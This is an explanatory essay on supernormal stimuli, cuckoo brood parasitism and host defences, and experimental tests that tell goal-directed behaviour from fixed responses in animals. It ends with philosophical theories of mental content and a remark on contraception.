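| | Colour 1 | Colour 2 | Colour 3 | Colour 4 | Colour 5 | Colour 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency to peck | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Tendency to hold back | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
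| Difference | 4 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

The pigeon pecks most at colour 3, which was not part of its training, because going from colour 4 to colour 3 lowers the tendency to peck by one point but the tendency to hold back by two. By colour 1 the response has dropped again, as it did with Ross-Smith's thinnest rods. But the peak need not shift. If the tendency to peck at colour 4 were 12 instead of 10, the difference between the two tendencies there would be 9, and the pigeon would prefer the colour that had earned it food. To predict whether the peak will shift, we need to know how the pigeon generalizes from one colour to the next as well as which colours the experimenter rewarded.

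Ghirlanda and Enquist argued in 2003 that peak shift and supernormal responses are essentially the same thing, one learned and the other inherited. Others see them as two ends of a continuum. According to Ross-Smith, they differ in that peak shift can only exaggerate an existing feature, while supernormal responses may also favour a new one. The white stripes on the rod would be a new feature, unless they count as the segments of a worm.

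Enquist and Arak also modelled animals that respond to signals, using simple neural networks in which the strength of a response depends on weighted connections from a set of inputs. The networks' preferences for exaggeration pushed the signals towards supernormal forms for no adaptive reason. Jansson and Enquist later got similar results when they modelled the preferences of chickens.

These models show that a supernormal preference need not have been useful, but they can't show that any particular preference was useless, and the gull chicks' preference has a rival explanation involving food. The results are also likely to depend on the modeller's inputs, just as changing one number in the table removes the peak shift. A network that only had to distinguish bills from paler objects may well respond more strongly the redder an object is. If it also had to avoid very red objects, selection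 would have worked against that response. Applying the model to a real animal therefore requires knowing what its ancestors had to tell apart, which is hard to find out.

Natural signals may also fall short of what the receiver most prefers because they serve other functions. *Families on the spot* (2009) reports that when researchers enlarged the red spot of one yellow-legged gull in a pair, its partner doubled its feeding effort. The spot therefore influences mates as well as chicks. Ross-Smith adds that a more exciting bill could harm the young, since pecking uses energy and a chick has to turn from the bill to the food. So a preference can peak beyond the natural range even when nothing has gone wrong.

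For the same reason, a supernormal response is not by itself a mismatch. When a chick pecks at a knitting needle for 30 seconds, its behavior meets the previous section's tests of novelty and preference, but the chick loses very little. Meeting the fitness test requires separate evidence, which dummy experiments rarely provide.

### Preferences for things a species does not have

Some animals prefer features that their own species lacks. Males of the frog *Physalaemus pustulosus* add a suffix to their mating call. Males of a related species, *P. coloradorum*, do not, but Ryan and Rand (1993) reported that the females prefer calls with one. Males of the roughly 40 other species in the group lack it too, which suggests that the preference is older than the suffix. Jones and Hunter (1996) also found that female least auklets, small seabirds without crests, prefer males with artificial crests.

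The frogs are a stronger case than the least auklets. Two relatives of the least auklet, the crested and whiskered auklets, have crests. If the least auklet's ancestors also had crests and later lost them, the females would be showing an old preference for a trait their ancestors had. Someone watching least auklets today still couldn't see that preference, but it would not show how animals respond to something new in their history.

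Two common explanations for such preferences are that they are by-products of how a sensory system works, or that they serve another purpose, such as finding food. Females of several fish species prefer red mates whether or not their males are red in nature. Many red and orange foods contain carotenoids, pigments that animals need for their health and cannot make themselves, so an attraction to red may have helped these fish find nutritious food before it affected their choice of mates.

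If the preference comes from feeding, a biologist who knew the fish's diet might have guessed that a red male would attract mates. If it is a by-product, guessing this would have required detailed knowledge of the fish's eyes and brain. Records of past mate choices would not have been enough in either case, because the fish may never have had a red male to choose.

### How dummies mislead

A dummy always differs from the natural object in more ways than the experimenter intends. To test whether chicks respond to the ultraviolet light that the red spot reflects, Ross-Smith raised or lowered it on real gull heads. On the first day, chicks pecked more at both kinds of altered head than at the normal one. On the second day, the trend weakly reversed and pecking overall fell by about half. She had only one head of each kind, so any peculiarity of a single head could look like an effect of ultraviolet.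 The heads may also have been deteriorating. In later experiments, she made six copies of each model.

Colour is a common source of such errors. A chick's preference among colours depends on how bright they are, as the title of Delius and Thompson's *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences in Herring Gull Chicks* indicates. Repainting a model's bill to change its colour can easily change its brightness too. Hailman put white "food" in the bill of one model, expecting more pecks, but the chicks seemed frightened and many tried to hide. Black-headed gull chicks had pecked more at a model with food, but their food was red like the bill. The different responses may be due to the species or to the colour of the food.

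How an experimenter measures a preference also affects how strong it looks. Ross-Smith gave ten chicks a card with two red arms side by side, one plain and one with three white stripes. With stripes 3 mm wide, they pecked the striped arm 16.3 times and the plain one 1.4 times, a ratio of nearly 12 to 1. When chicks saw their models one at a time, the complete rod beat the long, thin, red bill without stripes by only 22.0 to 14.1. The objects differed between the two tests, so the comparison is rough. Still, a chick that nearly ignores a plain red object next to a striped one may peck it readily when there is nothing else. An animal that prefers a new option may therefore still respond to the old one.

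Responses to a model can even depend on the other models in the series. In Ross-Smith's table, the same kind of plain head got 10.4 pecks in one experiment and 20.1 in the other. She thinks the more exciting models in the second series made the chicks peck more at everything. Some animals do not respond at all, and leaving them out can distort the result. Hailman excluded nine chicks that had not pecked at any of the first three models, possibly because they were sleepy or their parents had just fed them. *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals* describes a choice experiment in which 22 of 62 newly hatched domestic chicks never left the centre, so the result applies only to the birds that moved.

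Results from one species often don't hold in another. Herring gull chicks peck more at a long, thin bill than at a normal one, but Hailman's laughing gull chicks pecked the long, thin bill 20.7 times a minute and the normal bill 26.8 times. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign of a supernormal effect. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, researchers expected recordings of cuckoo chicks to make barn swallows feed their young more, but the males fed them less. Knowing that animals often prefer exaggerated stimuli is therefore not enough to predict which exaggeration a particular species will prefer.

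This also applies to people. Grinde and Husselman (2022), in *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation*, give chocolate and pornography as examples of supernormal stimuli and use the idea to help explain art. Chocolate makers have adjusted their recipes for the greatest effect, which is close to mapping a response curve. Art has no such curve, and there is no agreed natural object to compare a painting with, so calling art a supernormal stimulus is more a suggestion than a finding.

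Experience can change a response within days or remove it altogether. Ross-Smith found that among chicks that had lived with their parents, flat card heads appealed to the youngest, while heavier and presumably older chicks responded more to solid models and real heads. But responses to dummies don't always fade as the animal matures. In incubator-hatched chicks, the preference for the rod grew stronger over the first two days.

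Tinbergen's review describes Seitz's 1940 study of the cichlid fish *Astatotilapia strigigena*. A male reared in isolation courted very simple models, including a silvery ball. Males that had grown up normally never courted any model, however accurately it imitated a female. A biologist who tested only the isolated male would have concluded that males of this species are liable to court shiny balls, which was false of those that had grown up among other fish.

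## How brood parasites exploit the cues their hosts rely on

Cuckoos are brood parasites, birds that lay their eggs in other birds' nests and leave the owners to raise the young. About 1% of bird species do this, according to biologist Rebecca Kilner's research group at the University of Cambridge. A cuckoo chick descends from chicks that got enough food from their foster parents, so selection has shaped it to trigger the parents' feeding response. No such process shaped asphalt to attract the mayflies that land on it.

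An accidental novelty such as asphalt misleads animals by coincidence, whereas parasites have evolved over many generations to exploit their hosts. The success of cuckoos is therefore weak evidence of how often an unselected novelty would mislead the same birds. Parasites can also evolve in response to their hosts' defences. When hosts get better at spotting cuckoo eggs, selection favours cuckoos whose eggs match the hosts' more closely, but asphalt would not change if mayflies evolved to avoid it.

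Most brood parasitism is also not new enough to the host to count as a mismatch, because parasite and host have evolved together. The brown-headed cowbird is an exception. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes how cowbirds spread through North America over two centuries as people cleared the forests, and so must have met many new hosts.

The common cuckoo's best-studied host is the reed warbler, a small bird that nests in reedbeds. The female cuckoo removes one warbler egg and lays her own, all in under ten seconds. Her chick hatches first and, still naked and blind, pushes everything else out of the nest. The warblers feed it in the nest for about 20 days and for another two weeks after it leaves. Common cuckoo chicks can grow to six times their hosts' weight.

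### How one chick gets the food of four

Reed warblers bring a lone cuckoo chick about as much food as an average brood of their own. Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998) investigated how the chick gets this much food in *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls*. They first tested whether the chick's size was the reason, by replacing warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick that weighed as much as a cuckoo. The warblers fed these chicks only about as often as they would feed one young warbler.

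Next they played a cuckoo's begging calls from a loudspeaker by the nest, and the warblers fed the blackbird or thrush as much as they would a cuckoo. Recordings of a whole warbler brood had the same effect. As a check on the method, they also played recordings beside normal broods. The calls of a cuckoo or a brood increased feeding there, while a single warbler chick's calls made no difference.

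The experiment also compares accidental novelty with novelty that evolved to exploit the host. A blackbird chick in a warbler's nest is large and strange, but blackbirds did not evolve to exploit warblers, and the warblers fed it a single chick's ration.

Kilner, Noble and Davies followed this up in *Nature* in 1999 and found that warbler parents set their feeding rate by the area of open mouths they see and the rate of calling they hear. Together, these cues indicate the chicks' need more accurately than either does alone. The cuckoo chick shows too little open mouth and makes up for it by calling faster. To illustrate with an invented rule, suppose parents make two feeding trips an hour for each open mouth and three more for each call per second. The call rates below are approximately those in the 1998 study.

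| In the nest | Open mouths | Calls per second | Trips per hour under the invented rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four reed warbler chicks | 4 | 3.6 | 18.8 |
| One cuckoo chick | 1 | 5.6 | 18.8 |
| One blackbird chick | 1 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Under this rule, the cuckoo has to call faster than a whole brood because it must also make up for three missing mouths. The real relationship is unlikely to be so simple, and a cuckoo's mouth is bigger than a warbler's. In the interview *Revisiting Kilner et al. 1999* (Sridhar 2017), Kilner explained that her team had one equation relating chicks' need to their begging and another relating begging to feeding. The equations use different units, so she saw no way to combine them and test whether parents supply exactly what their chicks demand.

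She and her colleagues wanted to know whether cuckoo chicks have a special trick, and she concluded that they "just tap into the existing rules". Kilner and Davies (1999), in *How selfish is a cuckoo chick?*, also tested whether the cuckoo calls so fast because it needs more food than a warbler brood or to avoid rejection. The evidence supported neither explanation.

Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, an Asian species, solves the same problem visually. Tanaka and Ueda (2005), in *Horsfield's Hawk-Cuckoo Nestlings Simulate Multiple Gapes for Begging*, describe a patch of skin on the chick's wing that is the same colour as its gape, the inside of its open mouth. The chick displays the patch when a foster parent arrives with food, as if there were another chick in the nest. When the researchers painted the patches black, the chicks got less food, according to Live Science's *Murder and Deceit*. The patches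 don't look much like mouths to people, but the nest is fairly dark.

### Do the tricks work on other hosts?

If selection fits a parasite to particular hosts, its tricks should work less well on other hosts. Butchart, Kilner and colleagues (2003) compared the cuckoos that specialize on four host species. The cuckoos adjusted their rate of calling to the way each host responds, but they did not match the sound of each host's notes. Some chicks adjust their calls within their own lifetime. According to *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds*, a newly hatched Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo calls like the young of its usual host, the superb fairy-wren. When researchers moved these chicks to the nests of buff-rumped thornbills, their calls changed until they closely resembled those of young thornbills.

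*Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (2025) supports the same conclusion. In this experiment in China, cuckoo calls made male barn swallows feed their young less, and females also fed less when the calls came from cuckoos in warbler nests. Cuckoos had parasitized 62 of 373 oriental reed warbler nests in the study area, while the researchers knew of only about one parasitized swallow nest a year nearby. Because the swallows had their own young in the nest, the experiment does not show how they would feed a cuckoo.

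Other results count against a close fit between call and host. The same paper cites Li and Hauber's finding that common cuckoo calls made red-winged blackbirds, an American species, feed more, and an experiment in which the calls of a South American cowbird increased feeding by great tits, which it does not parasitize. So a stimulus that selection shaped for one host may work on another by accident, though it may not.

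### When to reject an egg

Hosts have defences too. Reed warblers learn what their own eggs look like and throw out eggs that look different. A 2014 University of Cambridge news item reports that some hosts have evolved "signature" patterns on their eggs that make foreign eggs easier to spot. Species that nest in holes or feed their young on seeds, which cuckoos cannot use as hosts, rarely reject odd eggs. Davies takes this as evidence that rejection evolved in response to cuckoos.

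The difficulty is that a warbler may throw out the wrong egg. Davies works through the payoffs from a study he published with Brooke and Kacelnik in 1996, counting the warbler's own eggs that survive:

1. A nest without a cuckoo egg holds four warbler eggs. A nest with one holds three, because the cuckoo has removed an egg.
2. A warbler that accepts the cuckoo's egg ends up with none of its own, since the chick will push them out.
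3. A warbler that tries to reject a well-matched cuckoo egg picks the right one 70% of the time. It cracks half an egg of its own on average while doing so, which leaves 2.5. In the other 30% of cases the cuckoo stays and the warbler ends up with nothing. The average is 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 eggs.
4. A warbler that tries to reject when there is no cuckoo egg makes a mistake 30% of the time and loses 1.2 eggs when it does. The average cost is 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36 eggs.

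Rejection benefits the host when the chance of parasitism, *p*, times the loss that rejection avoids exceeds the chance of no parasitism times the loss from a mistaken rejection. This means *p* × 1.75 > (1 − *p*) × 0.36, which is true when *p* is above about 17%. Davies gives 19%, apparently because he rounded one of the payoffs.

| Chance of parasitism | Eggs left if the warbler accepts | Eggs left if it tries to reject | Better policy |
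|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (Britain as a whole) | 3.76 | 3.53 | Accept |
| 9% (Davies's fenland sites, 1986) | 3.64 | 3.47 | Accept |
| 17% (break-even point) | 3.32 | 3.32 | Either |
| 22% (the same sites, 1985) | 3.12 | 3.22 | Reject |

At the average British rate of parasitism, warblers that accept every egg lose their whole brood in six nests out of a hundred, but still do better than warblers that try to reject parasitic eggs. Someone who films one of those six nests sees a bird work for weeks to raise the chick that destroyed its brood, but doesn't see the eggs that other warblers kept because they too accepted every egg.

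The result depends heavily on how often warblers make mistakes in nests without a cuckoo egg. Davies and his colleagues assumed that this error rate is 30%, the same as in parasitized nests. If it were 3%, the break-even point would fall to about 2%, and warblers should also reject at the average British parasitism rate. In *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism*, Lindholm (1999) used different figures and calculated that where cuckoos parasitize 1% of nests, accepting is better if a warbler would wrongly reject an egg in more than about one nest in 190. Nobody had measured the actual error rate.

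The birds' behaviour offers better support. The warblers rejected 3% of well-matched model eggs, but 56% after Davies and Brooke had placed a stuffed cuckoo on the nest. At Wicken Fen, parasitism fell from 22% of nests in 1985 to between 2% and 6% in 1995–1997, and the warblers' rejection of badly matched model eggs fell from 75% of nests to 25%. Davies considers this too fast for genetic change, so individual birds were probably adjusting to the risk.

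Lindholm also found that some warblers recognize a foreign egg but keep it. At sites with few or no parasitized nests, some birds pecked a hard model egg up to 100 times in half an hour, plainly trying to break it. About half of them then accepted the egg, whereas birds that pecked one at Wicken Fen went on to reject it. Her explanation is that where there are no cuckoos, an odd egg is probably the warbler's own, so removing it is not worth much effort. It is unclear how the birds judge the risk, because neither a stuffed cuckoo nor recorded cuckoo calls increased rejection where parasitism was absent or rare.

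So a warbler that cared only about raising its own young could still have good reason to accept a cuckoo's egg. Raising the cuckoo would not serve that goal, but it would not show that the bird had a defective or alien goal. Warblers' behaviour fits the payoffs well, but this does not show that they have the goal of raising their own young, because selection could have produced the same pattern of behaviour in a bird that represents no outcome at all.

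### Acceptance that is harder to defend

Uncertainty cannot explain every case. Dunnocks lay plain turquoise eggs and accept the cuckoo's brown spotted ones, although cuckoos parasitize them about as often as hosts that have evolved rejection. Davies considers two explanations. Such hosts may not have had time to evolve a defence, or rejecting eggs may do them more harm on average than accepting them, even when the eggs don't match.

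Cowbirds provide the best evidence that hosts need time to evolve defenses. Grassland and scrub hosts, which have lived with brown-headed cowbirds the longest, reject cowbird eggs more than forest species that met them recently. Among the old hosts, species that lose more young to cowbirds also reject more eggs, but the new hosts show no such relationship. The new hosts come closest to a real mismatch, since their acceptance of cowbird eggs may simply be left over from a time without cowbirds.

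There is also evidence that rejecting a parasite's egg can harm the host. Some hosts have bills too small to remove a thick-shelled cowbird egg, so they must either accept it or abandon the nest. Magpies that reject great spotted cuckoo eggs risk having the cuckoos destroy their brood in retaliation. Davies expects both explanations to be right for some hosts.

It is harder to explain why warblers accept cuckoo chicks than why they accept cuckoo eggs, because a warbler seems unlikely to be unsure about a chick six times its own size. But once the cuckoo has hatched and thrown out the host's eggs and chicks, rejecting it can no longer save the brood. At most, rejection saves the parents some work and perhaps leaves time for them to breed again. The biologist Arnon Lotem has also calculated that accepting any chick in the nest works better than learning to recognize chicks when a bird might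 learn the wrong one from its first brood. On this view, accepting every chick is a good rule even though it ignores evidence that would identify the cuckoo in a particular nest.

Some hosts do reject chicks. Kilner told Sridhar that it was "a complete shock" when she and Naomi Langmore discovered this in Australia. Superb fairy-wrens abandon some cuckoo chicks. The Cambridge group reports that the wrens respond to a chick that is alone in the nest or has the wrong begging call, and that they improve with experience. They are less likely to abandon Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chicks, which sound like young fairy-wrens, than shining bronze-cuckoo chicks, which do not.

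In 2016 Kilner still did not know exactly why reed warblers have no such defence. There is still less evidence on chicks than on eggs. *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* (2026) describes the conflict over chicks as a major gap in knowledge, especially after they leave the nest. Researchers are starting to fill this gap. Attisano (2026) lists five papers from 2018 to 2025 on a cuckoo and its host in New Caledonia, including one on how the birds tell apart nestlings that come in several forms.

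### What a parasite's success reveals

A parasite's success helps identify the cues its host uses to make decisions. Host parents work as hard for a lone cuckoo chick as they would for a whole brood, so experimenters knew to look for a signal that substitutes for the sight of a brood.

Tanaka and Ueda (2005), in *Signal exploitation by parasitic young in birds*, distinguish parasites that exploit the signals host chicks normally use to communicate with their parents from parasites that exploit some other sensitivity of the host. The cuckoo's begging belongs in the first group and reveals the rule warblers follow when feeding their own young. The second group comes closer to exposing a hidden preference, because the host's own chicks never reveal the sensitivity. Eggs may be a similar case. Herring gulls preferred a model egg slightly larger and more finely speckled than their own, and Davies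 notes that cuckoo eggs tend to differ from host eggs in both these ways.

However, the parasite's most striking feature need not be the one that gets it fed. In *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, Nobel, Davies and colleagues (1999) artificially reddened the mouths of young robins, dunnocks and reed warblers, and the parents gave them no extra food. This was evidence against the idea, which biologists had often supposed true, that hosts found the cuckoo's bright red mouth irresistible. The question may still be open, because Tanaka, Morimoto and colleagues (2011) object in *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos* that earlier experiments took no account of how birds see colour.

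The parasite's success also doesn't show why a host responds to a cue. Female cuckoos have a call that may imitate a sparrowhawk, and Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Female Cuckoo Calls Deceive Their Hosts by Evoking Nest-Leaving Behavior*, found that it made oriental reed warblers leave their nests more often than the calls of male cuckoos or doves did. The cuckoo would get access to the nest whether a warbler left because it understood the danger from hawks and wanted to survive or because the sound simply triggered flight.

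## Telling a goal from a fixed response to a cue

There are three ways to explain why a male jewel beetle mounts a beer bottle. He may want just what he has found, something brown, shiny and bumpy. He may want a female and mistake the bottle for one. Or he may want nothing, and the sight of the glass merely triggers a routine. His behavior looks the same in all three cases, but learning that the bottle is not a female would make him leave only if he wanted a female.

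The table shows what each explanation predicts in three tests. The "real thing" is whatever the cue used to accompany, such as a female or water.

| Test | The animal wants the cue | The animal wants the real thing and is mistaken | The animal runs a routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the real thing worthless to it | Carries on | Stops | Carries on |
| Let it learn that responding to the cue does not bring the real thing | Carries on | Stops | Carries on |
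| Block its usual way of reaching the cue | Looks for another way | Looks for another way until it learns the truth | Repeats the usual movement or gives up |

Only blocking the route distinguishes an animal that wants the cue from one that runs a routine. The tests also assume that the animal can detect its mistake, which the mayflies on the asphalt perhaps could not. An experimenter therefore has to check that an animal has learned the new fact before drawing any conclusion from its failure to change its behavior.

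### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists call the first test outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then made one group ill after it ate the food it had worked for, so that it learned to dislike that food, and taught a control group to dislike the free food. Finally, they let both groups press the lever but delivered no food. The rats that now disliked the food they had worked for pressed less than the control group.

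Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats also couldn't have learned during the final test that pressing brought something nasty, since pressing brought nothing. They had learned separately that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad, and they had to combine the two. A rat that had learned only to press at the sight of the lever would have had no reason to slow down.

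According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Adams discovered that moderately trained rats press less once the food is devalued, while heavily trained rats keep pressing, and many later experiments had the same result. Dickinson argued that pressing becomes a habit because a heavily trained rat no longer experiences food coming faster when it presses more and slower when it presses less, not because of the amount of training itself. The same behaviour can therefore be goal-directed or habitual depending on training, so an animal that fails the devaluation test now may still have acquired the behaviour in pursuit of a goal.

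Other experiments show that the length of training alone isn't enough to tell whether an animal is acting out of habit. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), rats that had just drunk alcohol pressed less for it even after at least 100 training sessions, though individual rats varied. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017) reports a clear effect of devaluation after 16 sessions but not after two or eight. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, a lever slid into the cage at the start of each trial, and rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but soon lost that sensitivity.

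The same animal can pass the test for one behaviour and fail it for another. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* (2021) describes mice that could press a lever, check for a reward and lick. After long training, devaluing the reward no longer affected their lever pressing, but it did affect their checking and licking. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a particular behaviour has a goal than whether the animal has one.

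An observation by the ethologist Konrad Lorenz comes close to a devaluation test outside the lever box. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* (Cofnas, 2016) describes a cat shut in a room while live mice are let in one after another. The cat eats several mice, kills a few more without eating them, then catches mice and lets them go, and finally only stalks them. The cat keeps stalking after eating has lost its value, so a meal cannot be all that drives the stalking. Cofnas explains that prey often escapes, so a cat needs to stalk more often than it eats. But the cat may want to stalk for its own sake, or the sight of a mouse may simply trigger stalking, and either would explain why a full cat still stalks.

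When a lever only signals that food is coming, some rats go to the food cup and others go to the lever. In *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*, the rats that went to the cup responded less after eating their fill, even after extended training. Earlier studies had found that rats that went to the lever kept responding as before when the food lost its value. These rats might want the lever itself, or the lever might trigger their approach. An experimenter could test this by giving them a new task whose only result is that the lever appears. A rat that learned the task would evidently want the lever, though wanting it need not mean liking it, a distinction that matters for drugs.

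### Breaking the link between action and outcome

In a contingency test the outcome keeps its value, but the action no longer makes a difference to whether the animal gets it. Psychologists measure the difference an action makes as

ΔP = P(outcome if the action occurs) − P(outcome if it does not).

*Impairments in action–outcome learning in schizophrenia* describes a version for people, in which participants tilted an on-screen vending machine left or right to get two different snacks. Each tilt delivered its snack with probability 0.2. Later, one of the snacks also dropped with probability 0.2 whenever the participant did nothing for a second. ΔP was then 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 for that snack and 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 for the other.

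Both tilts still produced a reward equally often, so a person who repeated whatever had led to a reward would have kept making both. Only someone who also noticed what happened without tilting had a reason to stop making one of them.

Free rewards can reduce an animal's efforts simply because drinking leaves it less time to press. The marmoset experiment in *Controlling one's world* controlled for this by giving free juice in both conditions. The free juice was the same as the juice the marmosets could earn in one condition and different in the other. Experimenters counted the marmosets as goal-directed if they worked less when the juices were the same than when they differed.

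People sometimes keep performing an action they know is useless. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* reports that the behaviour of people with this disorder can fail to match what they know about whether an action produces its outcome. An experimenter who only asked them whether the action worked would miss this.

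### An egg outside the nest

An animal with a goal may find another way to reach it when the usual way fails. Finding another way is good evidence of a goal, but failing to find one is weaker evidence against a goal, because the animal may lack the skill.

Egg-rolling in the greylag goose, which Lorenz and Tinbergen described in 1938, is a common example of a fixed response. When an egg lies outside the nest, the goose stretches her neck over it and draws it back with the underside of her bill, making small sideways movements that keep it from rolling away. If someone removes the egg after she has begun, she keeps drawing her bill back to the nest, but the sideways movements stop.

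The goose's stroke continues without the egg, although her steering depends on it. This does not reveal why she started. A tennis player may complete a swing after the ball has gone past, but that doesn't mean the player did not want to hit it. Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, propose that in goal-directed behaviour an animal often chooses what to pursue and then runs a sequence it has already learned, which makes it less flexible than if it deliberated at every step. Their account concerns learned sequences and the goose's stroke is probably innate, but an innate stroke could serve a goal in the same way.

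To find out whether the goose wants the egg in the nest, researchers would have to test her decision to start retrieving it. If she acts on that goal, she might push the egg round a low barrier that made the stroke useless, or try using a foot. She might also leave eggs where they were if they lost their value to her. Her response to an oversized or oddly coloured egg would not show whether she has the goal, because a goose that wanted her own egg back could mistake another object for it.

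### The wasp that was supposed to repeat itself for ever

A digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* feeds her young on paralysed crickets. She leaves each cricket at the entrance of her burrow, goes inside, comes back out and drags it in. In the well-known version of the story, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches each time she goes inside. She brings it back to the entrance and goes in again without it forty times, and never pulls it straight in.

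The engineer Dean Wooldridge told the Sphex story in 1963 to show that insect behaviour is mechanical. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such behaviour, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story for about 30 years. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced the story to the French naturalist Henri Fabre and collected the results of later tests.

| Who ran the test | How often the wasps repeated the visit |
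|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | Forty times in one wasp, but wasps of the same species in another colony stopped after a few trials |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, around 1900 | No more than seven times in any of three tests on one wasp |
| Baerends, 1941 | Up to 20 times in a related species, before the wasps dragged the prey in |
| Teschner, 1959 | No more than three or four times in another related species |
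| Brockmann, 1985 | 12 of 31 wasps repeated it in all 15 trials, 10 broke the pattern, 5 gave up searching and 4 did not finish for other reasons |

Fabre reported a second colony, with flexible wasps, within a few lines of the famous forty repetitions, but he treated those wasps as a minority. Wooldridge's likely source, a popular book of 1931, gave the Peckhams' contrary result in the same paragraph as Fabre's. Wooldridge left out that result and Fabre's name, which made the story hard to check. Keijzer quotes one later author who claimed that an experimenter can make *all* *Sphex* wasps repeat the routine this way.

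Some wasps do keep repeating the visit to the burrow, as Brockmann's twelve did, but this may be useful. Teschner pointed out that some wasps go inside to turn round, so they can come out head first and grab the prey. Brockmann thought that going back in was almost certainly an adaptive response to prey that can easily get stuck in the burrow.

The cricket test is also a poor test of whether the wasp has a goal, because it does not make the cricket worthless or break the link between dragging the cricket and getting it inside. The wasp fetches the cricket back every time, and her usual method would work if the experimenter stopped interfering. A creature that wanted a cricket in its burrow, and had good reason to check the burrow first, could behave the same way.

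Teschner's wasp number 91 came closer to passing a detour test. Her burrow was on a steep, sandy slope, and six times her caterpillar slid away before she could turn and grab it. On the seventh attempt she gripped it in the middle, hauled it above the entrance and held it back with her legs while she turned. She may have found this method by chance, and a single success by one wasp is weak evidence, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that she could only follow a fixed series of steps.

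### What the frog's eye tells the frog

Often nobody can run such tests, and the only evidence about what an animal represents is its history of selection. Philosophers have argued for decades about how much that history can settle. Their standard example is a frog that shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, including a pellet. A state in the frog's visual system triggers the snap. If that state represents flies or food, a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake, but if it represents small, dark, moving things, the frog saw the pellet correctly and was just unlucky that it wasn't food.

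The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* surveys theories on which a mental state's content depends on biological function, usually meaning what selection favoured it for. Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, but he saw a difficulty with ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull the bacteria towards magnetic north and so down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone with a bar magnet can draw them upwards, which kills them. In that case, the magnets misrepresent the bacteria's surroundings if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but work perfectly if it is to indicate the local magnetic field.

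Dretske's first solution was to require that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. Its state would then represent the thing itself, because there would be no fixed list of signs for it to represent instead. This closely resembles a detour test applied to perception. The requirement seems too strict for innate senses, and Dretske later applied it only to content that can explain behaviour.

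Ruth Millikan looks instead at the systems that use the state. Snapping helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so on her theory the state represents frog food. Critics object that snapping also helped only if the food carried no deadly infection and no crow was standing nearby, and that it would be odd to include all this in what the frog represents. Karen Neander looks at what the visual system evolved to respond to. A frog's eyes can't detect nutrients, so selection can't have favoured a response to nutrients, and on her theory the state represents something small, dark and moving. Frogs can still make mistakes on this theory, as when frogs with certain brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand, or even their own limbs.

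Jerry Fodor doubted that the history of selection could settle whether a frog represents flies or small, dark, moving things. If the two always coincided in the frog's surroundings, snapping at one was exactly as useful as snapping at the other. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts both pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so pumping is their function. This reply works less well for frogs, because the fly's appearance triggered the snap and its nutrients fed the frog, so both helped cause the frog's success. The full history does not by itself determine which one the frog represents. Neander and Millikan get definite answers only by adding a principle about which link in the causal chain counts, and they add different principles.

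*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* cites more than a dozen attempts to solve the problem. David Papineau thinks there may be no definite answer for animals without separate beliefs and desires, and Dennett sees no harm in that.

Paul Pietroski's example of an imaginary species, the kimu, suggests why behavioural tests would still be worth running. The kimu enjoy the sight of red, which draws them to a hilltop every morning. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the trait spreads by selection only because of this. Millikan accepts that on her theory the kimu's state represents fewer snorf in that direction. But if someone plants a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will walk eagerly up to it. A biologist who thought the kimu wanted to avoid snorf would have to add that they can't recognize snorf near anything red, whereas one who thought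 they wanted to see red would have predicted that they would approach the flag. To predict what an animal will do with a new option, it is more useful to know what the animal responds to than why the response spread.

The dispute matters for contraception because of Papineau's theory of desire, which holds that the content of a desire is the effect for which selection favoured it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that a person wants sex, while what matters for fitness is the babies or the bonding. If sexual desire were a desire for babies, people on the pill would be frustrating their own desire, and contraception would no longer show that their goals differ from what selection rewarded. Most people would find that a strange way to describe them, and the tests provide a better description.

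### People who know what the pill does

People who use contraceptives know that sex is unlikely to lead to a child, since preventing pregnancy is usually why they use them. They have in effect run a contingency test on themselves, because contraception reduces the effect of sex on their chance of having a child from large to very small. If children were the only outcome that kept people interested in sex, contraceptive users should lose interest, but on the whole they do not.

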